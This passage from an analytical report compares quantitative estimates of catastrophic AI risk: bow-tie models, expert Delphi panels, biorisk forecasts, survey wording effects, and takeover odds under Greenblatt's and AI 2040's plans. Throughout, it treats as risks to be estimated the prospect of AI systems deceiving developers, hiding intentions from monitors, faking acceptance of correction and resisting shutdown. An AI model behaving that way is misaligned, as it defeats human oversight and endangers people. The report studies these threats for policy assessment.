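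That range is far too narrow to represent real uncertainty about AI. The simulation draws each input independently, so high values for some inputs usually offset low values for others. But someone who is too optimistic about one barrier may well be too optimistic about all of them. The total is about 4 per cent with every input at its lowest value and about 30 per cent with every input at its highest. Even this wider range depends on the model's structure being correct.

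The inputs come from papers, reports and surveys about AI risk, but the preprint's appendix often notes that a value was inferred because there was no direct figure. Some of these inferences are weak. The appendix credits Carlsmith with a figure of about 65 per cent for AI resisting shutdown, but neither of the premises he put at 65 per cent is about shutdown. The preprint also notes that its result agrees with expert estimates, but this adds little support because many of its inputs came from the same literature.

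The right-hand side of the bow-tie has six consequences, from infrastructure collapse to human disempowerment or extinction, each with its own barriers. Under the central values, the chance of the consequence that groups human marginalisation, disempowerment and extinction is about 3 per cent. An assessor would have to split that figure before using it in a table with separate columns for extinction and permanent AI control.

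The preprint combines all six consequences into an expected severity of 1.85 on a scale of 1 to 10. It describes this as the severity once people have lost control, and concludes that mitigation would usually work. However, its formula has already multiplied the severity by the 12.8 per cent chance of losing control. Dividing by that chance gives about 14, which is above the top of the scale because the formula adds the scores of consequences that may occur together. The 1.85 figure is therefore no evidence that a loss of control would usually be mild.

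The model's structure also determines how much each policy appears to help. When the preprint makes alignment techniques as reliable as its assumed ranges allow, the risk falls by about 10 per cent of its original value. The same test cuts the risk by 5 to 6 per cent for international rules and about 4 per cent for access controls. The preprint reports no such test for limits on computing power, but the same calculation gives a cut of about 12 per cent, mainly because those limits appear on three of the six routes. A treaty that reduced the failure rates of computing limits and international rules by 10 percentage points each would lower the total risk from 12.4 to 10.3 per cent.

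Audits have much less effect here than in the invented four-step chain because they appear on only one route. Halving their failure rate would lower the total from 12.4 to 11.5 per cent. But good audits could also reveal deception or a faulty shutdown mechanism. Adding audits to those two routes would increase their estimated effect, even without new evidence about how well they work. A policy's estimated effect may therefore be low only because the model leaves out some of what the policy does.

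The model assumes that unspecified international rules would work 45 per cent of the time, so its 12.8 per cent figure does not correspond to a clearly defined policy either. To fill a row of the policy table, an assessor would have to choose a policy, such as the FRONTIER Act or the draft agreement on superintelligence, and estimate how reliable each barrier would be under it.

### Whether listing more pathways inflates the risk

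A model that leaves out pathways to catastrophe can understate the risk. Carlsmith's chain covers only AI that seeks power because of problems with its objectives, so it excludes seizures of power by people and disasters caused by misuse. His 5 per cent is therefore not an estimate of all existential risk from AI, and he didn't present it as one.

But adding pathways can inflate the total if they overlap, as the risks in the survey by Saeri and colleagues do. The preprint adds its six threats as if no two could happen together, even though an AI system that deceived its developers to gain resources and then disabled its shutdown switch would fit three rows of the table. If the six threats were independent, the total would be 11.8 per cent instead of 12.4. If they were different descriptions of the same event, it could be as low as 2.7 per cent, the figure for deception alone. Without barriers,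 adding the threats can even give an impossible probability, since their chances of arising add up to 128 per cent at their highest values.

The same model may also understate the risk, because it assumes that barriers fail independently. An AI that can hide its intentions from monitors might also pretend to accept correction during training. If all three barriers against deception failed whenever the most reliable one did, the chance of losing control by that route would be 9 per cent, more than three times the figure in the table. The preprint acknowledges that linked failures could make the risk higher. Adding overlapping threats raises the estimated total and multiplying linked barriers lowers it, but the two errors may not cancel out.

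Sienicki and Sienicki argue that blocking one pathway can reduce the risk from that pathway, but that a claim about overall risk also requires checking for alternative routes and shared weaknesses. They decline to give a numerical probability of extinction. They also reject a single formula that multiplies capability, autonomy and access, because misuse and organisational failure can cause great harm even when systems have little autonomy. Modelling each pathway as a separate chain of steps avoids that problem, but the assessor still has to combine the chains without counting the same catastrophe twice.

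An assessor could do this by using the pathways as a checklist to calculate the probability of the end state. They would first estimate the chance of lasting AI control through deception, then the chance of reaching it through gradual dependence in futures where deception had not already caused it, and so on. Each catastrophe would count once, under the first pathway that led to it. Where several pathways depend on how hard alignment is, the assessor would make separate estimates for the hard and easy cases and average the final results.

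A missing pathway does not always affect the comparison between policies. Suppose the model in the audit example omitted a further 5 per cent risk that did not overlap with the others and that audits could not change. The totals would be 25 per cent under current policy and 14 per cent with audits, instead of 20 and 9. Audits would still remove 11 percentage points of risk, though this would be 44 per cent of the total instead of 55. But if audits made the missing catastrophe more likely, the model would overstate their benefit and could rank the two policies in the wrong order.

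## What expert panels estimate with and without mitigation

The six probabilities in Carlsmith's chain came from one person, whereas expert elicitation collects probabilities from many experts in a structured way, so readers can see how far they agree. In most such surveys, each respondent gives a single forecast and has to guess what governments will do. Saeri and colleagues asked respondents to estimate every risk with and without mitigation, though they described the mitigation in one sentence. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how accurately people forecast, asked about specific safeguards against engineered epidemics.

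### The Delphi panel's estimates

Saeri and colleagues ran their three anonymous rounds, a format called the Delphi method, in September, October and November 2025. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among the five levels of the severity scale for the period to September 2030, once assuming business as usual and once assuming "pragmatic mitigations". The figures below are the average share that experts put on the catastrophic level.

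| Risk | Experts in the area | Business as usual (95% interval) | Pragmatic mitigations | Proportional reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% | 43% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% | 39% |
| Misalignment | 125 | About 17% | 9% | 47% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% | 58% |

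Saeri and colleagues report that the estimate for misalignment falls by 8 points to 9 per cent with mitigation, which implies about 17 per cent without it. They round the figures under mitigation, so the reductions in the last column are accurate to within about three points.

With mitigation, the estimates for all 24 risks fell, but none fell below 5 per cent. Five risks remained above 10 per cent, including environmental harm (12 per cent) and inequality and unemployment (11 per cent). Thirty-four experts claimed knowledge of environmental harm, the fewest for any risk.

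The largest risks tended to fall most in percentage points. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may consider these risks easier to reduce, may know of work already under way, or may have had more room to lower a high number. The last reason could explain much of the pattern. If mitigation halved every risk, one that started at 20 per cent would fall by 10 points, while one that started at 12 per cent would fall by 6.

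Competitive dynamics has the largest proportional reduction in the table. This is surprising because Saeri and colleagues argue that competition discourages developers from taking precautions, which suggests that modest efforts might reduce this risk least. The estimate for power centralisation fell least. One expert explained that the companies developing AI are often best placed to capture its benefits, and that technical measures can't easily break this cycle.

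A different group of experts produced each row, so a gap between two rows may reflect who answered. The comparison between the two scenarios is more reliable because the same people answered for both. The fall in estimates was statistically significant for every risk. But experts were likely to give lower estimates for a scenario in which governments and companies make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce risk, so the fact that estimates fell is weak evidence that any particular measure works.

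### An unspecified package and average beliefs

The term "pragmatic mitigations" leaves open all seven questions that define a policy, such as whom it binds and what happens to violators. Saeri and colleagues kept the description short because they feared that a more specific one, such as a share of GDP, would anchor experts on a number whose practical meaning was unclear. They accept that experts may have pictured different sets of mitigations.

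Suppose one expert pictures companies testing their own models and expects a risk to fall from 20 to 18 per cent. Another pictures compulsory licences and inspections and expects it to fall from 20 to 4 per cent. Their average estimate falls from 20 to 11 per cent, a 45 per cent reduction, which is close to the panel's results. A government that relied on that average and adopted only company testing would expect a 45 per cent reduction, although the expert who pictured that policy expected 10 per cent. The survey also left out the cost, feasibility and side effects of mitigation, so its with-mitigation estimates can't be used as the estimates for any real policy.

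A few high estimates can also pull the mean well above what most experts believe. If eight experts put a risk at 5 per cent and two put it at 65 per cent, the mean is 17 per cent. The panel disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe. On misalignment, some experts doubted that AI has goals of its own, while others thought a failure was unlikely but could be very fast and destructive. The 95 per cent intervals show how much the mean might change with a different sample of similar experts, but not how far experts in general might be wrong.

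The panel may have leaned towards high estimates. Saeri and colleagues invited 826 people, directly or on a colleague's recommendation, and 163 of them completed the survey. The team recruited others partly through a public form on which people could nominate themselves. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues do, and panel members rated the risks they had chosen to study. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They wanted specialists because general forecasters lack the knowledge to tell 24 technical risks apart, but they concede that specialists may be less well calibrated, meaning that the events they call 20 per cent likely may not happen 20 per cent of the time.

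Public accounts can easily omit these qualifications. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* opens with a one-in-five chance of dangerous AI capabilities or mass harm "that could kill millions". A loss of $100 billion also counts as a catastrophe on the panel's scale, so an expert could have answered 20 per cent while thinking millions of deaths very unlikely. The research team argues in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* that most risk-management frameworks would treat a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable" and require mitigation. Those frameworks usually set limits for risks that engineers can estimate from tests and past failures. The team's paper describes its percentages as summaries of belief rather than calibrated frequencies, so comparing them with such limits supports concern more than a particular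 rule.

### Forecasts for named safeguards

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading general forecasters a much narrower question: how likely was it that humans would cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people? Participants then gave new probabilities assuming that AI had reached certain levels of ability, and again assuming that certain safeguards were in place.

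| Condition | Median expert's risk for 2028 |
| --- | --- |
| No condition | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with both safeguards in force | 0.4% |

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, one safeguard was a requirement that the most advanced models remain proprietary, so that nobody can download them, combined with measures against "jailbreaking", or tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions. The other was a law in major economies requiring companies that sell synthetic genetic material to check their customers and screen orders. On the median figures, AI's help with influenza adds 0.95 percentage points to the annual risk, and the two safeguards together remove 0.85, nearly nine-tenths of the increase.

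Naming the safeguards makes these answers far more useful than the Delphi panel's. Every expert judged roughly the same package, so their disagreements are about how well it would work. A government can check whether the package is in place. By late 2026 developers were still publishing powerful models for download that were only months behind closed models in hacking skill, so the 0.4 per cent figure does not describe current policy. An assessor could also ask for a separate estimate for gene-screening laws, but could not break down "pragmatic mitigations" in this way.

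Williams and colleagues' participants had to decide for themselves how well the anti-jailbreaking measures worked and how strictly governments enforced screening. They also gave conditional probabilities, not estimates of the policies' causal effects. An expert might assume that major economies would pass screening laws only after a near miss, and so give a higher risk than would remain if the laws were passed without one.

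The conditions in the table also came true sooner than expected. Most participants thought AI would match the top virologists on the troubleshooting test only after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the median expert's answers implied that the risk for 2028 would then rise from 0.3 to 1.5 per cent, but a separate survey begun later that year again found a median of 0.3 per cent. The two surveys had different panels and slightly different definitions of an outbreak, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, when a surprising result arrives, experts who made forecasts conditional on it may decide that the test measured less than they had thought.

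### A laboratory trial as a test of forecasters

The later survey also included a question with a known answer. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting contests) to predict the results of Hong and colleagues' trial of AI help for laboratory novices.

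| Share completing the three central tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters' median prediction | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median prediction | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters' median prediction | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' predictions fell between those of the other two groups. The virologists knew most about the tasks but made the worst predictions, perhaps because experienced people forget how hard a first attempt is. But the groups were small, and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

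Forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause an outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Before they knew the trial's results, the middle half of their answers ran from 0.005 to 1 per cent, a 200-fold range. Three months later, Parry and colleagues showed them the results and asked again. Of the 65 who replied, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent, and the range of answers narrowed considerably.

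The median forecaster put the outbreak risk at 0.7 per cent, rather than 0.3 per cent, when asked to imagine a later trial in which 25 per cent of AI users succeeded and only 5 per cent of the others did. In the forecasters' view, a fivefold gain in laboratory success would therefore only about double the risk, which is plausible because an attacker also needs materials, a dangerous virus and the intention to use it.

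The Delphi panel's 21 per cent for weapons and cyberattacks looks very high compared with these figures. If the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic stayed at 1.25 per cent, the chance of at least one in five years would be about 6 per cent. At 0.3 per cent a year, it would be about 1.5 per cent. Both results include epidemics that kill fewer than a million people, the Delphi panel's threshold. Most of the panel's 21 per cent must therefore come from other events, such as cyberattacks that cost more than $100 billion, or from a more pessimistic group of experts. The Delphi study also reports means, while the epidemic studies report medians, and a few very large answers usually raise a mean above the median.

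### Why experts and superforecasters disagree

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 compared the two groups' forecasts of much larger disasters. Its 89 superforecasters and 80 experts exchanged arguments for months and could earn rewards for persuading others. The table gives their median probabilities. A catastrophe here means the death of about a tenth of humanity.

| Event caused by AI | Superforecasters | Experts |
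| --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.1% | 12% |
| Human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The tournament's estimates were lower than the Delphi panel's partly because its threshold for a catastrophe required 800 times as many deaths and did not count financial losses. The Delphi panel's 21.5 per cent for dangerous capabilities is about 60 times the tournament experts' figure for 2030. The threshold alone would explain that gap if every tenfold rise in deaths made a catastrophe about four times less likely, which is plausible. It would explain the larger gap with the superforecasters only if each tenfold rise made a catastrophe about 14 times less likely, which is harder to believe. The tournament also took place mostly before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and many people have since become more worried about AI.

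Superforecasters and experts disagreed even within the tournament, where both answered the same questions. One likely reason is that people who expect AI to be dangerous are more likely to make a career of studying it. Superforecasters tend to start from how often similar events have happened and adjust slowly. This approach works well for elections and wars, but it produces low estimates for anything without a precedent, whether or not the danger is real.

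The groups may also differ more about speed than about the final outcome. The experts' estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe was 35 times the superforecasters' for 2030 but only about six times theirs for 2100. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks of discussion. At the end, the worried group still put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at about 20 per cent, and the sceptics put it at about 0.1 per cent. But for a broad set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the worried group's median estimate was 40 per cent and the sceptics' was 30 per cent. Many of the sceptics apparently expected serious trouble to come later, which would leave more time for policy to work.

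Past accuracy doesn't settle which group to trust. Superforecasters came closest to the result of the laboratory trial, where the experts expected too much of AI, but they were further off than the experts about progress in mathematics. In the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 2.3 per cent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the median expert gave 8.6 per cent. AI reached that standard in July 2025. A forecaster can underestimate AI's progress and still be right that greater abilities only slightly raise the risk of disaster.

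The gap between general forecasters and experts nearly disappears for some questions, such as those about epidemics in Williams and colleagues' study. Epidemics have happened before, and the questions defined exactly what AI could do and concerned an event two or three years away. Breaking a vague question about catastrophe into questions like these may therefore reduce disagreement more than further debate about the overall probability would.

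### How wording changes the answer

AI Impacts, a research group, surveys people who have published at leading AI conferences. Its 2023 survey reached 2,778 researchers and asked different groups of them differently worded questions about extinction. The general question was how likely advances in AI were to wipe out humanity or leave it severely and permanently disempowered. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the 1,321 people who answered this question gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent, and that the middle 90 per cent of their answers ran from 0 to 70 per cent.

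Another group gave a median probability of 10 per cent that human inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome. Taken together, the two medians are illogical, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction and so cannot be the more likely of the two. Describing a particular route to disaster seems to have made it easier to imagine. The 2022 edition of the survey produced the same two medians. A change of wording can therefore double the median, an effect about as large as the one the Delphi panel attributed to mitigation.

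The general question has no end date and does not specify which policies are in force, so its answers cannot go in the policy table. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) added an instruction to assume that companies proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention", which makes it closer to a question about business as usual. They asked people at a Harvard talk by Soares, the president of MIRI, about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 who answered both before and after the talk, the median answer rose from the 40 to 60 per cent band to the 60 to 80 per cent band.

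The difference from the researchers' 5 per cent does not measure the effect of the added words, because the audience had chosen to attend an event with an alarming title, picked from bands instead of writing a number, and answered more than two years later. Measuring that effect would require assigning the two wordings at random within one group. The change during the evening is better evidence of how unstable such estimates can be. After about an hour of talk and discussion, 60 per cent of those who knew little about the subject had raised their estimate and none had lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two had lowered their estimate and none had raised it.

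Kauk put the general AI Impacts question, word for word, to 241 language models from 33 developers in November 2026. The median answer was 10 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of answers lay between 3.5 and 15.8. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 4.6 percentage points, compared with 23 for the researchers. Kauk used a single wording, so the study does not show how much a different one would change the models' answers, but it does provide a baseline. Repeating the test with an end date, or with "under an international treaty" added, would take little effort and would show which phrases change the models' answers before a survey team puts them to experts.

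The models' agreement adds little evidence about the risk. Their training data probably include published surveys, and 18 per cent of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements and may suggest a consensus that does not exist among people. More expensive models gave higher estimates, from 7.0 per cent for a typical model at the low end of the price range to 13.2 per cent at the high end. Greater ability might explain this, but price is a poor measure of ability, and developers also train their models differently. An assessor who replaced a panel of experts with language models would get a narrow range of estimates and could mistake it for precision.

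### Whether such probabilities are too unreliable for policy

Narayanan and Kapoor, who favour resilience over limits on AI's abilities, argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. They consider three ways to justify a probability. The first is to count past cases, as insurers do with accidents, but AI has never destroyed humanity, and they think other extinctions and technologies are too different to use instead. The second is to calculate it from a theory, as astronomers do for asteroid impacts using the laws of physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of how AI affects society. The third is personal judgement, which they regard as little more than a feeling expressed as a number.

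Superforecasters have a good record on ordinary political and economic questions. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that this record is little evidence of skill at forecasting rare disasters, because nobody can collect enough cases to tell a good forecaster from a bad one. The epidemic study illustrates this. If the annual risk were 1.25 per cent without the two safeguards and 0.4 per cent with them, the chance of ten years without an epidemic would be 88 per cent without the safeguards and 96 per cent with them. A decade without an epidemic would therefore provide almost no evidence about whether the safeguards worked.

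The Delphi forecasts should in principle be easier to check. Under business as usual, 18 risks each have at least a 10 per cent chance of turning catastrophic by September 2030, so on average at least 1.8 of them should do so, even if the risks overlap. But business as usual assumed no additional measures against AI risks, and governments have already introduced some, so nobody will observe that scenario.

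Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine, and that a risk estimate that depends on whom the government asked does not meet that standard. They recommend that governments choose policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates.

One reply is that governments cannot avoid judgements about probability. A minister who rejects a halt because the danger is "speculative" is treating the risk as low enough to accept, and stating a figure would let others challenge that judgement. Scott Alexander argued similarly in 2024 that a probability expresses a belief clearly even when it rests on little information. These arguments support stating estimates but don't show that the estimates are reliable.

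Forecasters can be tested on the steps that lead to a disaster. Parry and colleagues could score predictions about the laboratory trial within months, and the results changed many people's estimates of the outbreak risk. But knowing who was right about the trial narrowed the disagreement about outbreaks only a little. The 15 forecasters who predicted the trial most accurately had initially given a median outbreak risk of 0.18 per cent, compared with 0.3 per cent for all forecasters.

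How much the unreliability of these estimates matters also depends on a policy's drawbacks. Suppose AI did enable half of non-experts to make influenza virus. By the experts' median estimates, the two safeguards would lower the annual chance of an epidemic by 0.85 percentage points, saving at least 850 lives a year on average. If the experts had overestimated the effect tenfold, the safeguards would still save at least 85 a year. Screening orders for genetic material might still be worthwhile in that case, but a ban on downloadable models might not be, because it would also affect a great deal of harmless research. A tenfold error could easily reverse a decision about halting AI development, since a halt could last decades. The tournament's experts and superforecasters differed by nearly that much on the chance of extinction.

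## Probabilities given for whole policy plans

A few researchers have estimated the risk under complete plans rather than single safeguards. Nearly all their figures concern AI takeover, in which AI systems with unintended goals seize lasting control. The estimates come from people who already consider that danger serious, and some of them helped write the plans they rated.

### Greenblatt's five plans

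*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) distinguishes five plans by how much political will each requires. With more political will, developers generally have more lead time, which is the time they can spend on safety before rivals overtake them.

- Plan A: Countries cooperate closely to slow AI down. This gives researchers about ten years for extensive safety work while AI improves under control.
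- Plan B: The US government secures a lead of one to three years. Developers use that time for a focused safety effort.
- Plan C: The leading company spends its lead of two to nine months on preventing misalignment. It then hands the work over to AI quickly, perhaps by makeshift methods.
- Plan D: Institutions show little interest, and a small team inside a company gets limited computing power to reduce the risk. The team tries to extract useful research from the AI and prepare a handover that is plausibly safe.
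- Plan E: Almost nobody makes a dedicated effort. The priority for anyone worried about takeover is then to create more political will.

Greenblatt put the risk of takeover at 7 per cent under Plan A and 75 per cent under Plan E. Moving one percentage point of probability from Plan E to Plan A would therefore lower the overall risk by 0.68 points.

Greenblatt nevertheless recommends working mainly on Plans C and D, which depend heavily on the staff and leaders of AI companies. This can make sense because a weaker plan may be much easier to bring about, just as campaigning for a testing law could achieve more than campaigning for a treaty in the earlier example. If the effort needed for that one-point move could instead shift five points from Plan E to a plan with an invented risk of 50 per cent, it would lower the overall risk by 1.25 points.

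### The odds given by the authors of *AI 2040*

Greenblatt and five others wrote *AI 2040*, whose recommended plan is also called Plan A. Both versions rely on international cooperation and allow about a decade for safety work. The *AI 2040* version is much more specific. It calls for public research, audited data centres and a pause when AI reaches the level of top human experts. In its Plan B, unlike Greenblatt's, the United States gains time by sabotaging China's AI projects.

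Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, reports a comparison that Lifland, another of the authors, made of the plans. The adoption odds below are the range given by five authors. The other figures are Lifland's medians across different ways of carrying out each plan, assuming that governments or companies attempt it from early 2029.

| Plan in *AI 2040* | Chance of adoption | Risk of AI takeover | Chance of a great future |
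| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: verified international slowdown | 3–15% | 28% | 42% |
| B: sabotage of China's projects | 8–15% | 50% | 25% |
| C+: US regulation without sabotage | 8–25% | 55% | 25% |
| C: leading company spends part of its lead on safety | 10–20% | 60% | 20% |
| D: race at nearly full speed | 25–50% | 75% | 10% |

Lifland has little confidence in the exact numbers but is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D. Under Plan A, he expects about six years between AI that can automate coding and AI capable of taking over, compared with about one year in a race. Plan A would also provide about a million researcher-years of safety work, compared with about 200 in a race.

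If the five plans in the table were the only possibilities, the overall risk would be between 56 and 65 per cent for any adoption odds within the authors' ranges. A greater chance of Plan A would not change this much, since its highest adoption figure is 15 per cent. The calculation leaves out other possibilities, such as a worldwide shutdown, and it combines five people's adoption odds with one person's estimates of risk.

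The authors disagree much more about the race than about Plan A. Hamamoto reports that their individual estimates of takeover risk range from 19 to 30 per cent under Plan A and from 45 to 90 per cent under Plan D, the race. Greenblatt gives the lowest figure for the race, and Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, gives the highest. Plan A would therefore lower the risk by 15 to 26 percentage points on Greenblatt's estimate and by 60 to 71 on Kokotajlo's. Both support the plan, but Kokotajlo has reason to accept far greater drawbacks to get it.

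Even Greenblatt's two sets of figures are hard to compare. His 2025 figure of 7 per cent for Plan A is well below the lowest figure any author gives for Plan A in *AI 2040*. He may have become more pessimistic, or he may have pictured a better-run plan in 2025.

Kokotajlo's figures also vary with the wording. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising a July interview with him, report a 5 to 20 per cent chance that governments adopt Plan A "or something like it", which is broader than adopting Plan A itself. They also report his estimate of roughly a 15 per cent chance of "total catastrophe" under Plan A. That is lower than any of the authors' estimates for takeover, so he may think some takeovers would fall short of total catastrophe, or may have assumed that governments would carry out the plan well. Under current conditions, he thinks it more likely than not that AI systems would turn on people.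 Lawfare describes a podcast in which he explains why he had already changed his estimate of adoption.

The adoption odds treat the plans as alternatives, but a country could start with one and move to another. Since August 2026 the AI Futures Project has suggested that the United States might regulate its own companies first and then seek an agreement with China, which would begin as Plan C+ and end as Plan A. A forecaster needs a rule for these cases, such as counting the plan in force when AI first becomes capable of taking over.

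Anyone who doubts that AI could soon become powerful enough to take over would give a low risk in every row. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee describes an "epistemic chasm" between people who think superintelligence implies near-omnipotence and people, like him, who do not. For people who share Lee's view, the difference in risk between Plan A and a race could be close to zero, which would leave little reason for an expensive slowdown. The commentary favours taking Plan A seriously, but says that people who don't expect superintelligence soon should oppose it.

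### Whether anything short of a halt is acceptable

Researchers at MIRI think that even Plan A allows too much AI development. In the comparison of four scenarios described earlier, Barnett and Scher judged the risk of catastrophe unacceptable in every scenario except the one that leads to an international halt. This position doesn't depend on a particular probability, since someone could accept Greenblatt's estimate of a 7 per cent chance of takeover under Plan A and still consider that risk unacceptable.

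Nate Soares, MIRI's president, also doubts that Plan A would work as written. According to *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, he expects people using AI to work on alignment to settle on wrong answers. He thinks the honest conclusion of their research would probably be that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like current methods, but he doubts that people would listen. Still, he does not think attempting Plan A is hopeless, because he can imagine it producing evidence that persuades world leaders to shut development down.

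*AI 2040* is sympathetic to a shutdown, which it calls Plan S, and says it might be better than Plan A. It still recommends Plan A because it expects a shutdown to collapse within about a decade and set off another race. Alignment research would also have made less progress by then, because researchers would have had only today's models to study. Rodriguez and Cox note that Plan A allows its pause to continue indefinitely if nobody has solved alignment, which makes it more similar to a shutdown.

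The choice between a shutdown and Plan A depends largely on how long the shutdown would last and how well Plan A would work. Suppose a lasting shutdown carries a 5 per cent risk of takeover, and one that collapses carries the 75 per cent risk that Lifland gives for a race. The shutdown would then need at least a 67 per cent chance of lasting to match his 28 per cent for Plan A. Someone who shares Soares's doubts might put the risk under Plan A at 70 per cent, in which case a shutdown would be better even with only an 8 per cent chance of lasting.

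### Christiano's estimates with and without effort

In 2023, Christiano put the chance of AI takeover at 22 per cent with realistic efforts to avoid it, and at perhaps 50 per cent with no policy effort. On these figures, such efforts would remove a little over half of the risk. He was somewhat optimistic that companies might avoid takeover without any new policy, simply because they wanted to make good products.

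He thought there was about a 50 per cent chance of takeover by AI systems that people had built if nobody made any effort to avoid it, compared with his unconditional estimate of 15 per cent. If that lack of effort continued indefinitely, he put the eventual risk at perhaps 80 to 90 per cent, assuming nothing else went wrong first. These figures are more than three years old and are mainly useful for showing how much the choice of comparison case matters.

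Christiano doubted that "no effort" was a fully coherent condition. A company that fixes a deceptive model because customers complain is making the model safer, but it may not be trying to prevent takeover. His figure of 50 per cent does not necessarily conflict with the 95 per cent given by the person he was debating, because the higher figure was conditional on people having tried some policies that proved inadequate. Alignment is probably hard if serious efforts have failed, but a world where nobody tries might still be safe because alignment turns out to be easy.

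### Separating policy from political will

Comparisons between plans have the same problem. Governments are more likely to adopt Plan A in a world that differs from ours in other ways, and those differences would affect the risk even without the plan. In the *AI 2040* story, several alarming events convince the US government that AI is getting out of control, according to *Introducing Plan A*, and the president is wise because the authors chose to write the story that way. A wise president who had seen those warnings would probably make a race less dangerous too.

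Plan A could also look less effective than it is if, as in the earlier example of strict rules, governments act mainly when AI is hard to control. Differences in timing can bias the comparison in either direction. A treaty's effect includes the extra years it creates, but not those that would have come anyway because AI progress was slow. Lifland's comparison avoids part of this problem by starting every plan in early 2029, but a forecaster may still picture more capable leaders under Plan A.

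In the invented example below, a well-prepared world has had clear warnings and has competent governments, while a poorly prepared one has neither.

| | Takeover risk under Plan A | Takeover risk in a race |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Well-prepared world | 20% | 45% |
| Poorly prepared world | 50% | 80% |

Suppose 90 per cent of worlds that adopt Plan A are well prepared, compared with 20 per cent of worlds that race. A forecaster who pictures typical examples of each will put the risk at 23 per cent under Plan A and 73 per cent in a race, a gap of 50 points. But adopting the plan lowers the risk by only 25 points in a well-prepared world and 30 points in a poorly prepared one.

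A survey could separate the two influences by asking forecasters for a third number, the risk if the United States and China were about to sign the agreement but it collapsed for a reason unrelated to AI, such as a president's sudden death, and a race followed. In the example, this risk would be 48.5 per cent, because 90 per cent of these worlds are still well prepared. Plan A therefore lowers the risk by 25.5 percentage points in the worlds that adopt it, from 48.5 to 23 per cent. The other 24.5 points of the gap come from better preparation.

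Another method is to give every forecaster the same description of the world on a particular date, including the most capable models, recent accidents, the political leaders and the size of the American lead. Forecasters would then estimate the risk under each plan. They would give separate estimates for easy and hard alignment, which would keep them from implicitly assuming that alignment is easier when they consider a plan they like.

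Neither method can remove political will entirely, because any plan needs some to work. If unwilling governments signed Plan A, they might appoint weak inspectors and ignore violations. Greenblatt defines his plans partly by their level of will, so his figures combine the effects of will and policy. They can help a campaigner judge how much safer the world might be if leaders cared much more about AI takeover, but a legislator choosing between two bills under the same leaders needs an estimate of what each bill would change.

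### Outcomes other than takeover

Greenblatt's 7 and 75 per cent cover only takeover by misaligned AI, not a dictator using obedient AI, a nuclear war over AI or an engineered pandemic. Lifland's figures for a great future show how much this could leave out. If a great future requires avoiding takeover, his figures imply a 30 per cent chance under Plan A of avoiding takeover but still falling short of a great future, and a 15 per cent chance in a race. The chance is lower in a race partly because takeover is more likely, which leaves fewer futures where something else could go wrong.

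Those 30 points could include a permanent dictatorship, a war from which people recover, or a peaceful but disappointing world. Lifland's figures do not separate these outcomes. *AI 2040* describes some of the other dangers in words. Hamamoto reports that it considers the risk of a third world war too high under a race and says a president or chief executive would be strongly tempted to use AI to become a dictator. *AI 2040* also predicts a high risk of war under the sabotage plan.

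In 2025, members of the AI Futures Project guessed that, if people avoided an AI takeover, the chance of a chief executive using AI to become dictator was between 2 and 20 per cent. In Lifland's figures for a race, people avoid takeover a quarter of the time, so this would add 0.5 to 5 percentage points to the risk of lasting rule by a small group. The same range cannot be applied directly to Plan A, because public research and competition between many developers are meant to make such a seizure of power harder. A complete estimate would need a new figure for dictatorship under each plan, along with figures for war, misuse and recoverable disasters.

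## When a policy lowers one risk and raises another

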